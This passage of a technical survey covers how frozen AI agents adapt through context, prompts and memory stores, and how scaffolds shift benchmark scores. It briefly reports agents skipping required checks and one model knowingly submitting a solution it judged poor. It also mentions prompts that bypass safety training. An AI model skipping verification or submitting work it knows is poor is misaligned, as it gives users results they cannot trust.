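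Let a be the output of the attention layer without the context, and d the change that the context makes to it. With the context, the first step of the MLP gives W(a + d). The question is whether a different matrix, W + dW, could give the same result from a alone. That requires

(W + dW)a = W(a + d), which simplifies to dW·a = Wd

Many matrices satisfy this equation. The smallest of them, measured by the sum of its squared entries, is

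dW = (Wd)aᵀ / |a|²

Here aᵀ is a written as a row, and |a|² is the sum of its squared entries. Multiplying dW by a confirms the formula, because aᵀa equals |a|² and cancels the denominator, leaving Wd. The formula works whenever a is not zero.

In a small example, a = (1, 0), d = (0, 2) and W = [[1, 1], [0, 1]], where each inner bracket is a row. With the context, the MLP receives a + d = (1, 2), and multiplying by W gives (3, 2). To get the same result without the context, we first calculate Wd = (2, 2). The formula then gives dW = [[2, 0], [2, 0]], so the new matrix is W + dW = [[3, 1], [2, 1]]. Multiplying this by a = (1, 0) also gives (3, 2). The later steps receive the same numbers, so the block's output is the same.

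Real blocks also have skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, and normalisation steps, which rescale the numbers. Dherin and colleagues extended the result to stacks of blocks with skip connections, where a bias, a list of numbers that the block adds at the end, changes along with the matrix. In a ten-layer transformer they trained on simple regression problems, the original model with its context and the altered model without it agreed to about one part in a million. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Innocenti and Achour, 2025) extends the result to every position in the text and to a more realistic arrangement of the normalisation steps.

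In *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks*, Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues (2026) covered the designs of current open models, including Gemma, Llama, Mistral and mixture-of-experts models (which use only some of their weights for each token). They asked a one-billion-weight version of Gemma 3 for a Martian weather forecast in the voice of an annoyed robot. Then they removed the request and all the text written so far, and recalculated the weight changes that replaced them before each new token. At high numerical precision, the altered model produced the same token as the original every time. At the lower precision common in practice, it matched 87.5% of the time, and a more stable version of the calculation raised this to 100%.

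### What the identity does not show

The model's weights stay fixed, and dW describes an update that would have given the same answer. Goldwaser and colleagues state explicitly that the equivalence doesn't establish what a transformer does when it learns from examples.

The update is also specific to one token. In the small example, suppose the next token has a = (0, 1) and the context changes it by d = (1, 0). The correct result is W(1, 1) = (2, 1), but the matrix calculated for the first token gives (1, 1), which is what the second token would have given with no context. The first update does nothing here because dW is a rank-one matrix whose rows are all multiples of the first token's aᵀ, so it has no effect on inputs at right angles to that a. The second token therefore needs its own dW. Fine-tuning makes one lasting set of changes that has to work for every token, whereas the implicit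 changes disappear when the scaffold removes the text that caused them.

Dherin and colleagues approximated the updates with one fixed matrix, fitted by least squares to the updates for up to 100 different queries with the same context. In a one-layer model trained on regression, this "thought patch" came close to reproducing the effect of the context, even for new queries. Since calculating the patch requires no gradients of a training loss, it could be a way to edit weights that are hard to train with gradients. But at best the patch would reproduce what the prompt already does, so it would save room in the context without giving the model a new ability.

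The identity also holds for any weights, including the random ones that a model has before training. Some dW could match the change that a context makes to an untrained network's output, but that change is useless. So the algebra cannot explain why examples improve a trained model's answers. Dherin and colleagues did find that as a trained model read more regression examples, its implicit updates reduced its error much as fine-tuning on the same examples did, and pointed in similar directions. But the model was trained specifically to solve regression problems from examples, so the result may not carry over to an agent reading error messages.

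A rank-one change can turn Wa into any result for a single token, so being rank one limits it little. The main constraint is on d, because the attention layer computes it with weights that fine-tuning can change but the prompt cannot.

### What a prompt cannot reach

Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, worked out what this constraint implies for prefix-tuning, in which the user places trained lists of numbers before the input at every layer of a frozen model. Every text prompt has an equivalent prefix, but many prefixes correspond to no text. Any limit on what prefixes can do therefore also applies to prompts placed before the input.

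An attention layer divides its attention among the tokens it can see, in shares that add up to one. Suppose that, for the current token, 60% goes to the word "salad" and 40% to "knife". A prefix that attracts half of the attention leaves 30% for "salad" and 20% for "knife". The ratio is still three to two, and in that layer no prefix can change it. If t is the layer's output without the prefix, p is the share of attention that the prefix takes and v is a fixed list of numbers that the prefix contributes, the new output is

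pv + (1 − p)t

Here t corresponds to a in the identity above, and the change is d = p(v − t). The prefix can move the output towards v by an amount that depends on the token, and a longer prefix can move it in more directions. Unlike fine-tuning, a prefix cannot change how the layer compares the words of the input.

This limit is strict only within one layer. A prefix shifts the first layer's output, so the second layer receives different input and may distribute its attention differently. Petrov and colleagues show that the second layer's attention score for a pair of words gains new terms that depend on one word or the other, but none that depends on both in a new way. They conclude that prefixes are probably less powerful than fine-tuning in deep models too, though they do not prove it.

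The experiments used very small transformers. One had learned to sort ten digits into ascending order with 91% accuracy. Fine-tuning all its weights taught it to sort in descending order with 85% accuracy, while prefix-tuning scored 0%. A second model had learned four tasks with nothing to indicate which one was wanted, so it got each right about a quarter of the time. A prefix could select any of the four with at least 90% accuracy. In a deeper model that knew the same four tasks, a prefix produced a new combination, sorting and then adding one to each digit, with 93% accuracy. But prefix-tuning reached only 1% on a task that needed a new skill, replacing each digit with the number of times it appears.

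In a four-layer model, a prefix scored 0% on the counting task. LoRA, which fine-tunes a small add-on to the weights, scored 92% while training the same number of values, so the prefix did not fail because it had too few values to adjust.

These experiments suggest that a prompt can select and combine skills already in the weights but may be unable to add new ones. If so, when a prompt makes a supposed tool behave as an agent, the model already had the necessary skills. Petrov and colleagues draw this conclusion about prompts that bypass a model's safety training. They take the success of these prompts as a sign that the training hid the unwanted skills without removing them.

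Two later results complicate this account for large models. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) found that prefixes do change attention patterns considerably in large language models, and more so as they get longer. Prefix-tuning still performed badly, which the paper therefore attributes to another cause. Petrov and colleagues' prediction that a model could not learn from its context to translate into a language it had never seen has also not held up well. In 2024 Google reported that Gemini 1.5, given a grammar of Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers, in its context, translated into it about as well as a person who had studied the same material. Gemini had presumably learned from other texts how to apply a grammar, so it may still have been combining old skills, but such combinations can evidently accomplish a lot.

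Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, reach a similar limit through probability. They treat a trained model as a Bayesian predictor, which starts with expectations about what kind of text it is reading and revises them as it reads. By Bayes' rule,

P(task | prompt) ∝ P(prompt | task) × P(task)

A prompt works by making one task much more probable than the others. If the training data gave a task zero probability, no prompt can raise it. Genewein and colleagues conclude that for some target tasks, even the best possible prompt falls short and only changing the weights will work.

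For an agent, P(task) depends on how much of the training text resembles the work. Logs of people typing commands, reading errors and trying again are common on the internet, so P(task) is well above zero for repairing a program. It may be close to zero for operating a company's unpublished system through commands that exist nowhere else, but a manual in the context can turn that task into the familiar one of following a manual.

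### Universality results

Other theorems appear to prove the opposite. Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2024), in *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator*, showed that a prefix can make a single attention head, one unit of an attention layer, approximate any continuous function. For functions that turn one sequence into another, a transformer whose depth grows in proportion to sequence length is enough. *Ask, and it shall be given*, from the 2025 ICLR conference, proves that prompting is Turing-complete, meaning that some transformer of finite size can compute anything a computer can, given the right prompt.

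The two kinds of theorem are compatible because they are about different models. The universality proofs show that suitable weights exist by choosing them so that the model carries out whatever the prompt encodes, much as a processor runs any program. The 2023 limits apply to a model already trained for other purposes. Petrov and colleagues note that their universal transformer never has to change how it distributes attention over the input, so the earlier limit does not restrict it. A developer releasing a tool has no reason to build it this way, and ordinary training may never produce such weights.

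*Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* (Hsu and Lai, 2026) removed the need for special weights by proving that a prompt can make a transformer with one attention layer and random, untrained weights approximate any function from a broad class of reasonably smooth ones. The prompt is "soft", meaning it consists of freely chosen lists of numbers instead of words. A frozen model's training might therefore seem not to matter.

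But the proof works by putting the answers in the prompt. Each item in the soft prompt encodes one point x_i and the value y_i of the function there. For a new point x, the attention layer returns a weighted average of the stored values, in which nearby points count for more:

output ≈ Σ w_i y_i / Σ w_i, where w_i = exp(−|x − x_i|² / 2h²)

Here h sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. This is kernel regression, a standard statistical method, and whoever writes the prompt must already know the function's value at many points. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the error shrinks in proportion to n^(−2α/(2α+D)), where n is the number of stored points, D is the number of input dimensions, and α, which is at most one, measures the function's smoothness. An agent's situations vary in far more than 20 dimensions, but even with D = 20 and α = 1, the exponent is −1/11, so reducing the error to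 a tenth would take 10¹¹ times as many points.

Soft prompts might still work on a model whose weights are designed to resist training. Developers design such weights to hinder gradient descent on the weights, but a user usually finds a soft prompt by gradient descent on the prompt, with the weights frozen. By the argument of Petrov and colleagues, however, a soft prompt would still mainly draw on skills that the model already has.

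### Limits on ordinary text

Most scaffolds prompt the model in plain text, which theorists call a hard prompt. In *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) proved several limits for text prompts on a fixed transformer. One is that short prompts cannot produce most long answers, whatever the model's weights. A model that always picks its most likely token gives one output for each prompt, and there are far fewer ten-token prompts than hundred-token answers.

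When the answer is much longer than the prompt, the prompt's influence fades as the answer goes on, and the average error per token ends up almost the same as without a prompt. When the prompt is much longer than both the question and the answer, the question has little influence, and the model tends to give the same answer to all questions with the same length and last token. A prompt whose length is proportional to the answer's can avoid both problems, for at least some models and tasks.

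Both problems have counterparts in an agent's run, where the goal is a short text at the top of a growing trajectory and the latest observation is a short text at the end of a long history. But the theorems apply only beyond some length that depends on the model, and Yu and colleagues do not calculate that length for any real system. Yu and colleagues also assume one fixed prompt followed by one uninterrupted answer. A scaffold makes a new call to the model for each action, so it can repeat the goal next to the latest observation and shorten the history when it gets too long.

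Finding a good prompt is also hard in the worst case. Yu and colleagues proved that deciding whether a prompt of reasonable length can reach a given error is NP-complete, so no known method is always fast. Their proof uses specially constructed transformers and tasks. Asking an instruction-tuned model to reply only in shell commands requires no such search, because the developer has trained it to respond to plain requests.

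These limits apply to a single call to the model, and an agent can sometimes get round them with a tool. No prefix could make the small sorting model sort in descending order, but a scaffold could reverse its ascending list with one line of code. A model that is poor at arithmetic can likewise call a calculator. The model still has to call the tool at the right time and use the result correctly. If the context cannot bring out that skill, the user has to supply it another way, such as through fixed rules in the scaffold or a second, trainable model like MemoPilot's memory writer.

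## Memory that lets a frozen agent improve with experience

The agents described so far begin every task with the same prompt. If one spends twenty steps on a wrong approach today, it will probably do the same tomorrow, because its context will contain nothing from today's run. A user who cannot train the model can still save text at the end of each task and add it to the context of later ones.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Autonomous Memory Agents*, break this cycle into four steps:

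1. Retrieve: the scaffold searches a memory store for entries relevant to the new task, usually by comparing embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text.
2. Act: the frozen model works on the task with those entries in its context.
3. Judge: a test, a person or another call to a model decides how well the attempt went.
4. Rewrite: a model draws lessons from the attempt and the verdict, and the scaffold updates the store.

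Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Memento*, put the first two steps into a formula. If s is the situation, a is a possible action and M is the memory store, the agent takes action a with probability

π(a | s, M) = Σ μ(c | s, M) × p(a | s, c)

The sum runs over every entry c in the store. μ is the probability that the scaffold retrieves c, and p is the probability that the frozen model takes action a after reading c. After the attempt, the scaffold adds (s, a, r) to the store, where r is the reward, 1 for success and 0 for failure.

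Suppose the store holds two entries. The model takes the right action 90% of the time after reading one and 20% after reading the other. If the scaffold retrieves each half the time, the agent is right 55% of the time. If the scaffold learns to pick the better entry nine times in ten, that rises to 83%, although p has not changed. Because π is a weighted average, better retrieval alone can't take the agent above 90%. Going higher requires a better entry that the model is able to use.

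Zhou and colleagues tried two ways of setting μ. The first retrieves the past tasks most similar to the new one. The second trains a small separate network to predict, from earlier results, whether a given entry will help with a given task. Like MemoPilot, the second method involves some training, but the model that acts stays frozen.

### A lesson carried from one task to the next

*Hippo* (Song, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports an example from WebArena, a set of imitation websites on which agents carry out tasks. On a site running GitLab, a program for hosting software projects, the agent had to create a private project called "planner" and add two people, Abishek and Vinta, as members. It succeeded in one of eight attempts.

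A link on the project's front page labelled "Invite team members and collaborators" caused part of the difficulty, because it only opens GitLab's documentation. Hippo, the memory system, wrote reflections on the failed attempts, compared all eight and stored one lesson. The lesson was to check the project's name and visibility, avoid mistaking the front-page link for the membership control, and send the invitation with the requested role.

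Four similar tasks followed, and the scaffold retrieved this lesson for each. By the fifth task in the series, the agent faced much the same page with a different context. In the formula, the lesson lowers p(click the front-page link | s, c) and raises p(open the members page | s, c). The agent succeeded in all eight attempts at each of the four tasks with the lesson, and failed all eight without memory.

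The tasks were close variants of one another, which is the easiest case for a memory. On WebArena, the system's judge also had access to the official result and the reference answer, which many users would lack. Other lessons worked less well. One about marking products as out of stock raised success from zero to four of eight attempts on one related task and from two to six on another. A lesson about adding up spending on food helped with one later task but made no difference to a second, because it led the agent to divide the shipping costs incorrectly for that task.

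### What the scaffold stores

Designers have tried several kinds of entry, and each would record the GitLab failure differently.

- **Raw trajectories.** The scaffold keeps the whole record, including the click on the wrong link and the page it opened. Nobody has to summarise it, so no summary can introduce an error, but it takes up a lot of context.
- **Reflections.** In Reflexion, which Shinn and colleagues introduced in 2023, the model writes a short account of what went wrong after a failed attempt and reads it before trying again. The reflection here would be a note that the link led to documentation.
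- **Runnable skills.** Voyager, a 2023 agent for the video game Minecraft, saves programs that have worked so that it can run them again. The equivalent for GitLab would be a function that adds a list of people to a project. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Memento-Skills*, store folders of instructions and code. After a failure, a model rewrites the skill it blames, and the scaffold restores the old version if the new one fails a test.
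- **Cases.** Memento stores the task, the plan and whether the plan succeeded. It keeps failures as well as successes, so the model can also see which plans to avoid.
- **Strategy notes.** ReasoningBank, by Ouyang and colleagues, extracts general strategies from both successes and failures, such as checking that a link performs an action before relying on it.
- **Optimised prompts.** GEPA, by Agrawal and colleagues, has no store to search. A model reads records of earlier runs and proposes changes to the prompt, and the program keeps the versions that score well. Every later task then starts from the improved prompt. Other systems search over the code of the whole scaffold in the same way.

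A saved program spares the model from working out each step again but may break when the website changes. A strategy note applies more widely but can be too general to help. Song and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Zhao and colleagues in which replacing condensed lessons with meaningless symbols did not consistently lower success, so in some cases the lessons were evidently contributing little.

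### Memento and GAIA

Memento's best-known results are on GAIA, a set of 450 questions that require web searches, file handling and other tools, and the hardest questions take up to 50 steps. Of its two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 read the cases and made plans, and o3 carried out the plans. Memento scored 87.88% on the validation questions, which put it at the top of that leaderboard in June 2025, and 79.40% on the test questions, where it used only cases it had collected during validation.

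The 87.88% is a Pass@3 score, which counts a question as solved if any of three attempts succeeds. The ordinary success rate, Pass@1, was 70.91% for the same pair of models. Pass@3 normally describes independent attempts, but here the later attempts could draw on cases from the earlier ones. Some of the difference between the two scores would have appeared without memory, just from trying three times.

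Zhou and colleagues also ran five rounds on a collection of factual questions, with and without the case memory. Accuracy rose from 80.46% to 85.44% with the learned retrieval network, and from 78.65% to 84.47% without any case memory, a slightly larger gain. So the memory added one or two points in each round, and something else produced most of the improvement between rounds. Elsewhere in the paper, removing the case memory lowered the score on the same collection from 80.4% to 72.2%, which is hard to reconcile with the five-round result. On three sets of questions that had contributed no cases to the memory, the memory added between 4.7 and 9.6 points.

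*Memento-Skills* has a cleaner test, with 100 GAIA questions for learning and a separate 65 for testing. The full system scored 66.0% on the test questions. A version that could retrieve skills but not rewrite them or create new ones after failures scored 52.3%, a difference of about nine questions. The source of the gain is unclear, because GAIA's questions have so little in common that most of the skills improved in training were never used in the test. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions grouped by subject, the agent often reused skills on new questions from the same subject, and its score rose from 17.9% to 38.7%.

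### Learning from feedback after release

Most users have no answer key, but they find out whether a job went well. Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (July 2026) asked in *Learning on the Job* whether a frozen agent can learn from that alone. They work for The Memory Company, which makes the memory system they tested.

The agent handled requests from simulated bank customers and could search about 700 policy documents. It attempted each of 97 tasks four times. In one condition it was told only whether each attempt had succeeded, and in another it also received the correct sequence of actions after a failure. After each attempt the model could write one rule, in the form "when this happens, do that". The table shows the percentage of all attempts that succeeded.

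| | No memory | Verdict only | Verdict and correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 6.4 | 10.3 | 17.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 24.8 | not tested | 39.7 |

The gains came when the agent repeated tasks. With corrections, Mistral Large solved 9 tasks on the first pass and 23 on the fourth, and Sonnet 5 improved from 26 to 48. The agent finished the first pass through all 97 tasks before repeating any, so late in that pass it could consult rules from dozens of earlier tasks. Yet first-pass results were close to those without memory, which suggests that rules learned on one task seldom helped with another.

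The store may therefore have simply been caching answers. Tablan and colleagues reply that the simulated customers vary what they say each time, and that each model benefited from rules the other had written. But those transfer tests used the same 97 tasks, so they show that another model can use the rules but not whether the rules apply to new problems. Rules that work only on familiar tasks may be enough for a bank that gets the same requests every week. The experiment also ran each condition only once, with feedback that was always correct.

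### Context against weight updates

If a user could either save experience as text or train on it, which would help more? Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, compared the two in November under one set of rules. Their model was Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model that had already been through post-training. They used 109 tasks from four environments:

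- 22 bugs in xarray, a Python library, from the SWE-bench Verified collection of real software problems
- 21 tasks with files in AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps
- 22 measurement tasks in ScienceWorld, a laboratory described in text
- 44 faulty queries to one financial database, from a collection called BIRD-Critic

The tasks in each environment share a code library, a set of apps or a database, so what an agent learns on one task may be useful on the next. The agent worked through the tasks one at a time, in five different orders. It made 16 attempts at each new task, and only these counted towards its score, so the score measures what it had learned from earlier tasks. It then adapted, made another round of attempts at the same task, adapted again and moved on.

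The scaffold put complete records of earlier attempts into the context, without summarizing or searching them. The version that worked best kept one successful attempt per task and stopped adding records once the space was full.

The main training method was GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning. For each attempt i it computes

Aᵢ = rᵢ − average reward of the 16 attempts

and then makes the tokens in attempts with a positive A more likely and those in attempts with a negative A less likely. If all 16 attempts earn the same reward, every A is zero and the model learns nothing from that round. Mirtaheri and colleagues also tried SDPO, in which a copy of the model sees a successful attempt or the grader's feedback, and training moves the model towards the copy's predictions. Both methods trained a small add-on to the weights.

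The table gives the percentage of scored attempts that succeeded, using the best memory version wherever there is a memory.

| | xarray | AppWorld | ScienceWorld | BIRD-Critic | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 13.4 | 57.7 | 15.6 | 28.5 | 28.8 |
| SDPO alone | 16.8 | 44.8 | 19.2 | 27.8 | 27.1 |
| GRPO alone | 21.8 | 61.3 | 31.8 | 33.1 | 37.0 |
| Context alone | 33.4 | 78.2 | 53.2 | 32.7 | 49.4 |
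| Context and SDPO | 35.2 | 76.8 | 50.2 | 30.6 | 48.2 |
| Context and GRPO | 37.6 | 74.5 | 58.1 | 36.3 | 51.6 |

Context alone added 20.6 points to the mean, and GRPO alone added 8.2. SDPO alone did slightly worse than no adaptation. Once the agent had the best memory, GRPO added only 2.2 points more, a small difference given that the standard errors of the two means are 1.0 and 1.3. It also lowered the AppWorld score. But GRPO raised the mean with all four versions of the memory that the team tried, by as much as 6.3 points, so it probably helps a little.

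This result is encouraging for someone with training-resistant weights, who would lose about two points out of 51.6 in these environments by being unable to train. The training was very light, though, at eight small updates per task, far less than the agent training a developer does before release. The experiment also started from a model that could already use tools, so it measures how well an existing agent adapts to a new workplace.

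### Skipped checks

With the records in context, the agents looked up less code, read less documentation and finished in fewer steps, apparently because the records already contained what they needed. But the agents also skipped checks that each new task required. On the database tasks, they increasingly submitted a corrected query without running any query first. In one run, they did this in all 16 attempts at the final task, whereas the agent without memory always ran a query before submitting.

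Adding GRPO brought back some of the checking while keeping the other savings. With both memory and GRPO, the agents at first ran fewer queries, as they had with memory alone, then returned towards the original rate as training continued. In the other environments, GRPO also made them more likely to rerun a test after editing code, read back the final state of an app or inspect an experiment in progress. A likely reason is that GRPO rewards results, so training favours checking when attempts that check succeed and attempts that don't fail, whereas a record in the context only shows what worked on an earlier task.

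One AppWorld task asked the agent to split a $119 electricity bill equally among four people, including the one who had paid. In a sample attempt with memory alone, the agent found the three roommates, asked each for $31.25 and stopped. It had requested a quarter of $125, possibly a figure left over from an earlier task. In a sample attempt with memory and GRPO, it calculated $29.75, sent the requests, read them back and submitted. The agent succeeded in all 16 attempts with memory and GRPO, compared with 10 with memory alone.

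Mirtaheri and colleagues caution that they have not shown that the extra checks caused the extra successes. If the checks did, a user who cannot train the model could get some of the same benefit from the scaffold, for instance by having it reject any database answer the agent has not first run.

### Comparisons that point the other way

Mirtaheri and colleagues cite a June 2026 study by Fallah and colleagues in which weight updates beat in-context learning. Its agents also learned as they went, but on an adversarial instruction-following task, and this difference in tasks may explain why the results disagree. An agent repairing one code library benefits from facts, such as where a function is defined, and text conveys facts well. Coping with adversarial instructions may depend more on habits, which a few records in the context might not change. Another system they cite, WHALE, alternates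 between improving the scaffold and fine-tuning the model, and the factor limiting its performance varied by domain.

Contrary to Fallah and colleagues, Agrawal and colleagues found that GEPA's prompt search could outperform reinforcement learning on a fixed set of training data. Wu and colleagues also report that their memory system, U-Mem, matched or beat GRPO. With Qwen2.5-7B on questions that require facts from several articles, accuracy was 37.8% without adaptation, 46.6% with GRPO and 52.4% with memory. But U-Mem had more information to learn from. GRPO received only a score for each answer, while U-Mem could get a correct solution from much stronger Gemini models when the small model failed, and store the lesson. The result is better read as evidence that a memory store is a good way to pass on a stronger model's knowledge. This would suit someone who owns a model that resists further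 training and can pay for access to a better one.

### How memory makes an agent worse

Reports of steady improvement usually come from short experiments. Song and colleagues ran a longer one, in which agents using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol learned from 400 programming tasks in sequence. The researchers periodically tested each agent on the first 50 tasks and on 50 it had never seen. ReasoningBank and Agent Workflow Memory, which stores recurring routines, both helped at first, but agents using them later did worse than the agent with no memory, on old and new tasks alike, while their memory stores kept growing.

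By the end, ReasoningBank held 665 entries, Agent Workflow Memory held 270 and Hippo held 83. Hippo's agent solved 86% of the old tasks and 82% of the new ones, more than 20 points above either of the others. Hippo compares each new lesson with related ones, discards duplicates and resolves conflicts by stating when each piece of advice applies. A version that only added entries scored 72% and 66%. Song and colleagues designed Hippo and ran the other two systems themselves, so independent tests may find a smaller gap, but the comparison between the two versions of Hippo also suggests that revising stored lessons helps. Wu and colleagues likewise found that U-Mem's accuracy fell from 52.4% to 49.2% when it could only add entries.

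Too much editing of memory also hurts performance. On WebArena, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 64.2% of the time without memory and 72.9% with Hippo. When the system could freely rewrite and merge old entries, success fell to 54.6%, well below the result without memory. Adding entries without editing them gave 70.1%, so a growing store does not always hurt performance, at least over a shorter run.

A single bad lesson can cause repeated failures because the scaffold keeps retrieving it. In an early version of Hippo, one task was to find projects with more than 100 stars to which the user had contributed. There were none, so the correct answer was "N/A". The model that wrote the lessons had access to this answer and stored the advice to return "N/A" if no project passed the threshold. On the next three related tasks, the agent retrieved that advice and answered "N/A" although suitable projects existed,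 failing all 24 attempts. A later version withheld the answer from the lesson-writing model and excluded successes that the judge classified as lucky. It stored a method for sorting the projects by stars instead, and all 24 attempts succeeded.

Judging is harder still when the agent has to judge its own work. According to Song and colleagues, ReasoningBank reported that one model judged its own attempts on WebArena's shopping site correctly 72.7% of the time. At that rate, more than a quarter of the judgments behind the stored lessons would be wrong.

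Moving memories between models has had mixed results. Tablan and colleagues cite MemCollab, a 2026 study in which one model's memories could make another perform worse than it did with no memory, because they recorded the first model's habits along with facts about the task. In Tablan and colleagues' own experiment, Mistral Large and Sonnet 5 each improved when given rules the other had written. Mistral Large rose from 6.4% to 28.9%, more than it gained from its own rules, and Sonnet 5 rose from 24.8% to 31.4%. Their system stores short rules and requires the model writing them to tie each one to a recognisable situation, which may leave less room for that model's habits. Memories can also transfer poorly between environments. When Mirtaheri and colleagues tested agents in one environment with memories from three others, results improved on xarray and got worse on AppWorld.

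The last constraint is space in the context window. Mirtaheri and colleagues allowed about 76,000 tokens for past attempts. On xarray, where attempts are long, the versions that kept failures as well as successes had room for only three to six of the 21 earlier tasks by the end. An agent can save space by keeping its records in a larger store and retrieving only some of them, but retrieving too many hurts performance. U-Mem did best with three entries from each of its stores, at 52.4%, and fell to 48.8% with ten. Memento did best with four cases. But a few good records can be enough. With about three earlier xarray tasks in its context, the frozen agent fixed 35.6% of the bugs, compared with 13.4% when it had none.

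## How far results move when only the scaffold changes

A memory store is one part of a scaffold, along with the instructions, the tools, the format of the results and the rule for what to drop when the context fills up. To measure how much these choices matter, researchers run one model on a fixed set of tasks in several scaffolds. They then run several models in one scaffold and compare how much the scores vary in each case.

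Let B(m, h) be the percentage of tasks that model m completes in scaffold h. If every model runs in every scaffold, the variance of the scores splits into three parts:

variance of B = model part + scaffold part + interaction

The model part is the variance of the models' averages across scaffolds, and the scaffold part is the variance of the scaffolds' averages across models. The interaction is the remainder, which is large when a scaffold that helps one model does little for another, or harms it.

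*Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a study of the source code of coding agents, points out that if two agents differ in both model and scaffold, you can't tell which one caused a difference in their behaviour. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, cite an experiment in which ten runs of one unchanged agent on SWE-bench Verified differed by up to 6 points. A smaller gap between two scaffolds run once each could easily be luck.

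### Large effects

*Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) analysed the 134 entries on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard, which date from 2023 to 2025. For models that appeared in at least two scaffolds, the median gap between a model's best and worst scaffold was 15.6 points. This was larger than the median gap between the best and worst model in the same scaffold, which was 12.0 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet appeared in nine scaffolds, and its scores ranged from 33.6% to 63.4%.

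They also fitted a formula in which each score is a constant plus a scaffold effect plus a model effect. The fitted effects spanned 37.6 points for scaffolds and 47.9 for models, so the two ranges were similar. But they estimated 16 numbers from only 20 combinations of model and scaffold, so neither range is precise.

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) reports a controlled experiment with preregistered hypotheses. Five models from three companies answered questions from GAIA's two easier levels, three times each. They worked in a ReAct loop, in a scaffold where the model wrote a full plan before acting, and in one that divided the work between a planner, an actor and a rater who reviewed progress. On the harder of the two levels, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 84% with the three roles and 56% with ReAct. The 28-point gap excludes runs that hit a software bug, and counting those runs as failures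 reduces it to 14 points. For GPT-5.5, the best and worst scaffolds were only 6 points apart on the same questions.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* that on long tasks, the scaffold often matters more than the choice among leading models of similar strength. Their evidence includes gaps that other teams reported between results from the same model in different scaffolds. Some of these gaps appear below as percentages of tasks completed.

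| Benchmark | Model | Change of scaffold | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | From a standard scaffold to Claude Code, Anthropic's own | 45.9 → 55.4 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Grok 4 | From SWE-agent to the developer's own | 58.6 → 72–75 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | From a general-purpose scaffold to SWE-agent | 34 → 68 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | GPT-5 | From a general-purpose scaffold to SWE-agent | 12 → 46 |

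They also ran their own experiment, testing three scaffolds on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The minimal scaffold could not compress the context or retry a failed tool call. The improved one could do both, and the full one also checked the agent's work at every step and could return to an earlier state.

| | Minimal | Improved | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 |
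| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 |

By the formula above, the scaffold accounts for about 88% of the variance in this table and the model for about 3%. Using a slightly different measure, Zhang and colleagues found that changing the scaffold produced 7.8 times as much variance as changing the model. GPT-5.4 was the best model in the minimal scaffold, Kimi K2.6 in the improved one and GLM-5.1 in the full one.

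### Small effects

A similar grid gave almost the opposite result. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) repaired a widely used set of long programming tasks and ran three open-weight models on all 642 of them, using three scaffolds. One scaffold, mini-SWE-agent, gives the model a single tool for running shell commands and is little more than the loop shown earlier. The other two, Pi and OpenCode, add tools for reading, searching and editing files.

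| | mini-SWE-agent | Pi | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6 | 96.6 | 96.4 |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5 | 96.0 | 97.7 |
| Inkling | 89.9 | 84.1 | 91.6 |

Across individual attempts, the task accounted for 32% of the variance in success, the model for 2.7% and the scaffold for 0.3%. Nearly all the rest was variation between attempts at the same task. The scaffold had more effect on token use. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task with the Pi scaffold and 2.6 million with mini-SWE-agent.

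In February 2026 METR tested whether commercial scaffolds beat the ones it uses for its own measurements. It compared their time horizons, meaning the length of task, in human working time, that an agent completes half the time. With Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Code had a longer horizon than a plain ReAct loop in 50.7% of bootstrap samples, which are random redraws of the results. A figure near 50% favors neither scaffold. METR's Triframe scaffold uses copies of the model to generate several possible actions at each step and other copies to rate them. With GPT-5, OpenAI's Codex beat Triframe in 14.5% of samples, which is not a statistically significant difference.

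METR found this unsurprising, since people mostly use the commercial products interactively and METR's tasks run without human input. GPT-5 in Codex ended many runs by offering further help, though no user was there to respond. Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code once found at the last step of its plan that its solution was poor, but submitted it anyway.

In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, a study for the 2026 ICML conference, Vats and Golev ran two models in three open-source scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks. For the same model, success rates differed across scaffolds by 0 to 8 percentage points, and only the largest gap was clearly more than chance. Tokens per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40. Each scaffold also had its own typical way of failing, such as idling until time ran out, which was the same for both models.

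None of these studies shows whether changing the scaffold does more than simply running the same agent again. Liu and Han tested this directly. They ran seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, and repeated many of the runs with nothing changed. On the 45 hardest tasks they used from SWE-bench Verified, they counted how many tasks passed in one run and failed in the other:

- 13% of tasks when they reran the same model in the same scaffold
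- 13% when they changed only the scaffold
- 26% when they changed only the model

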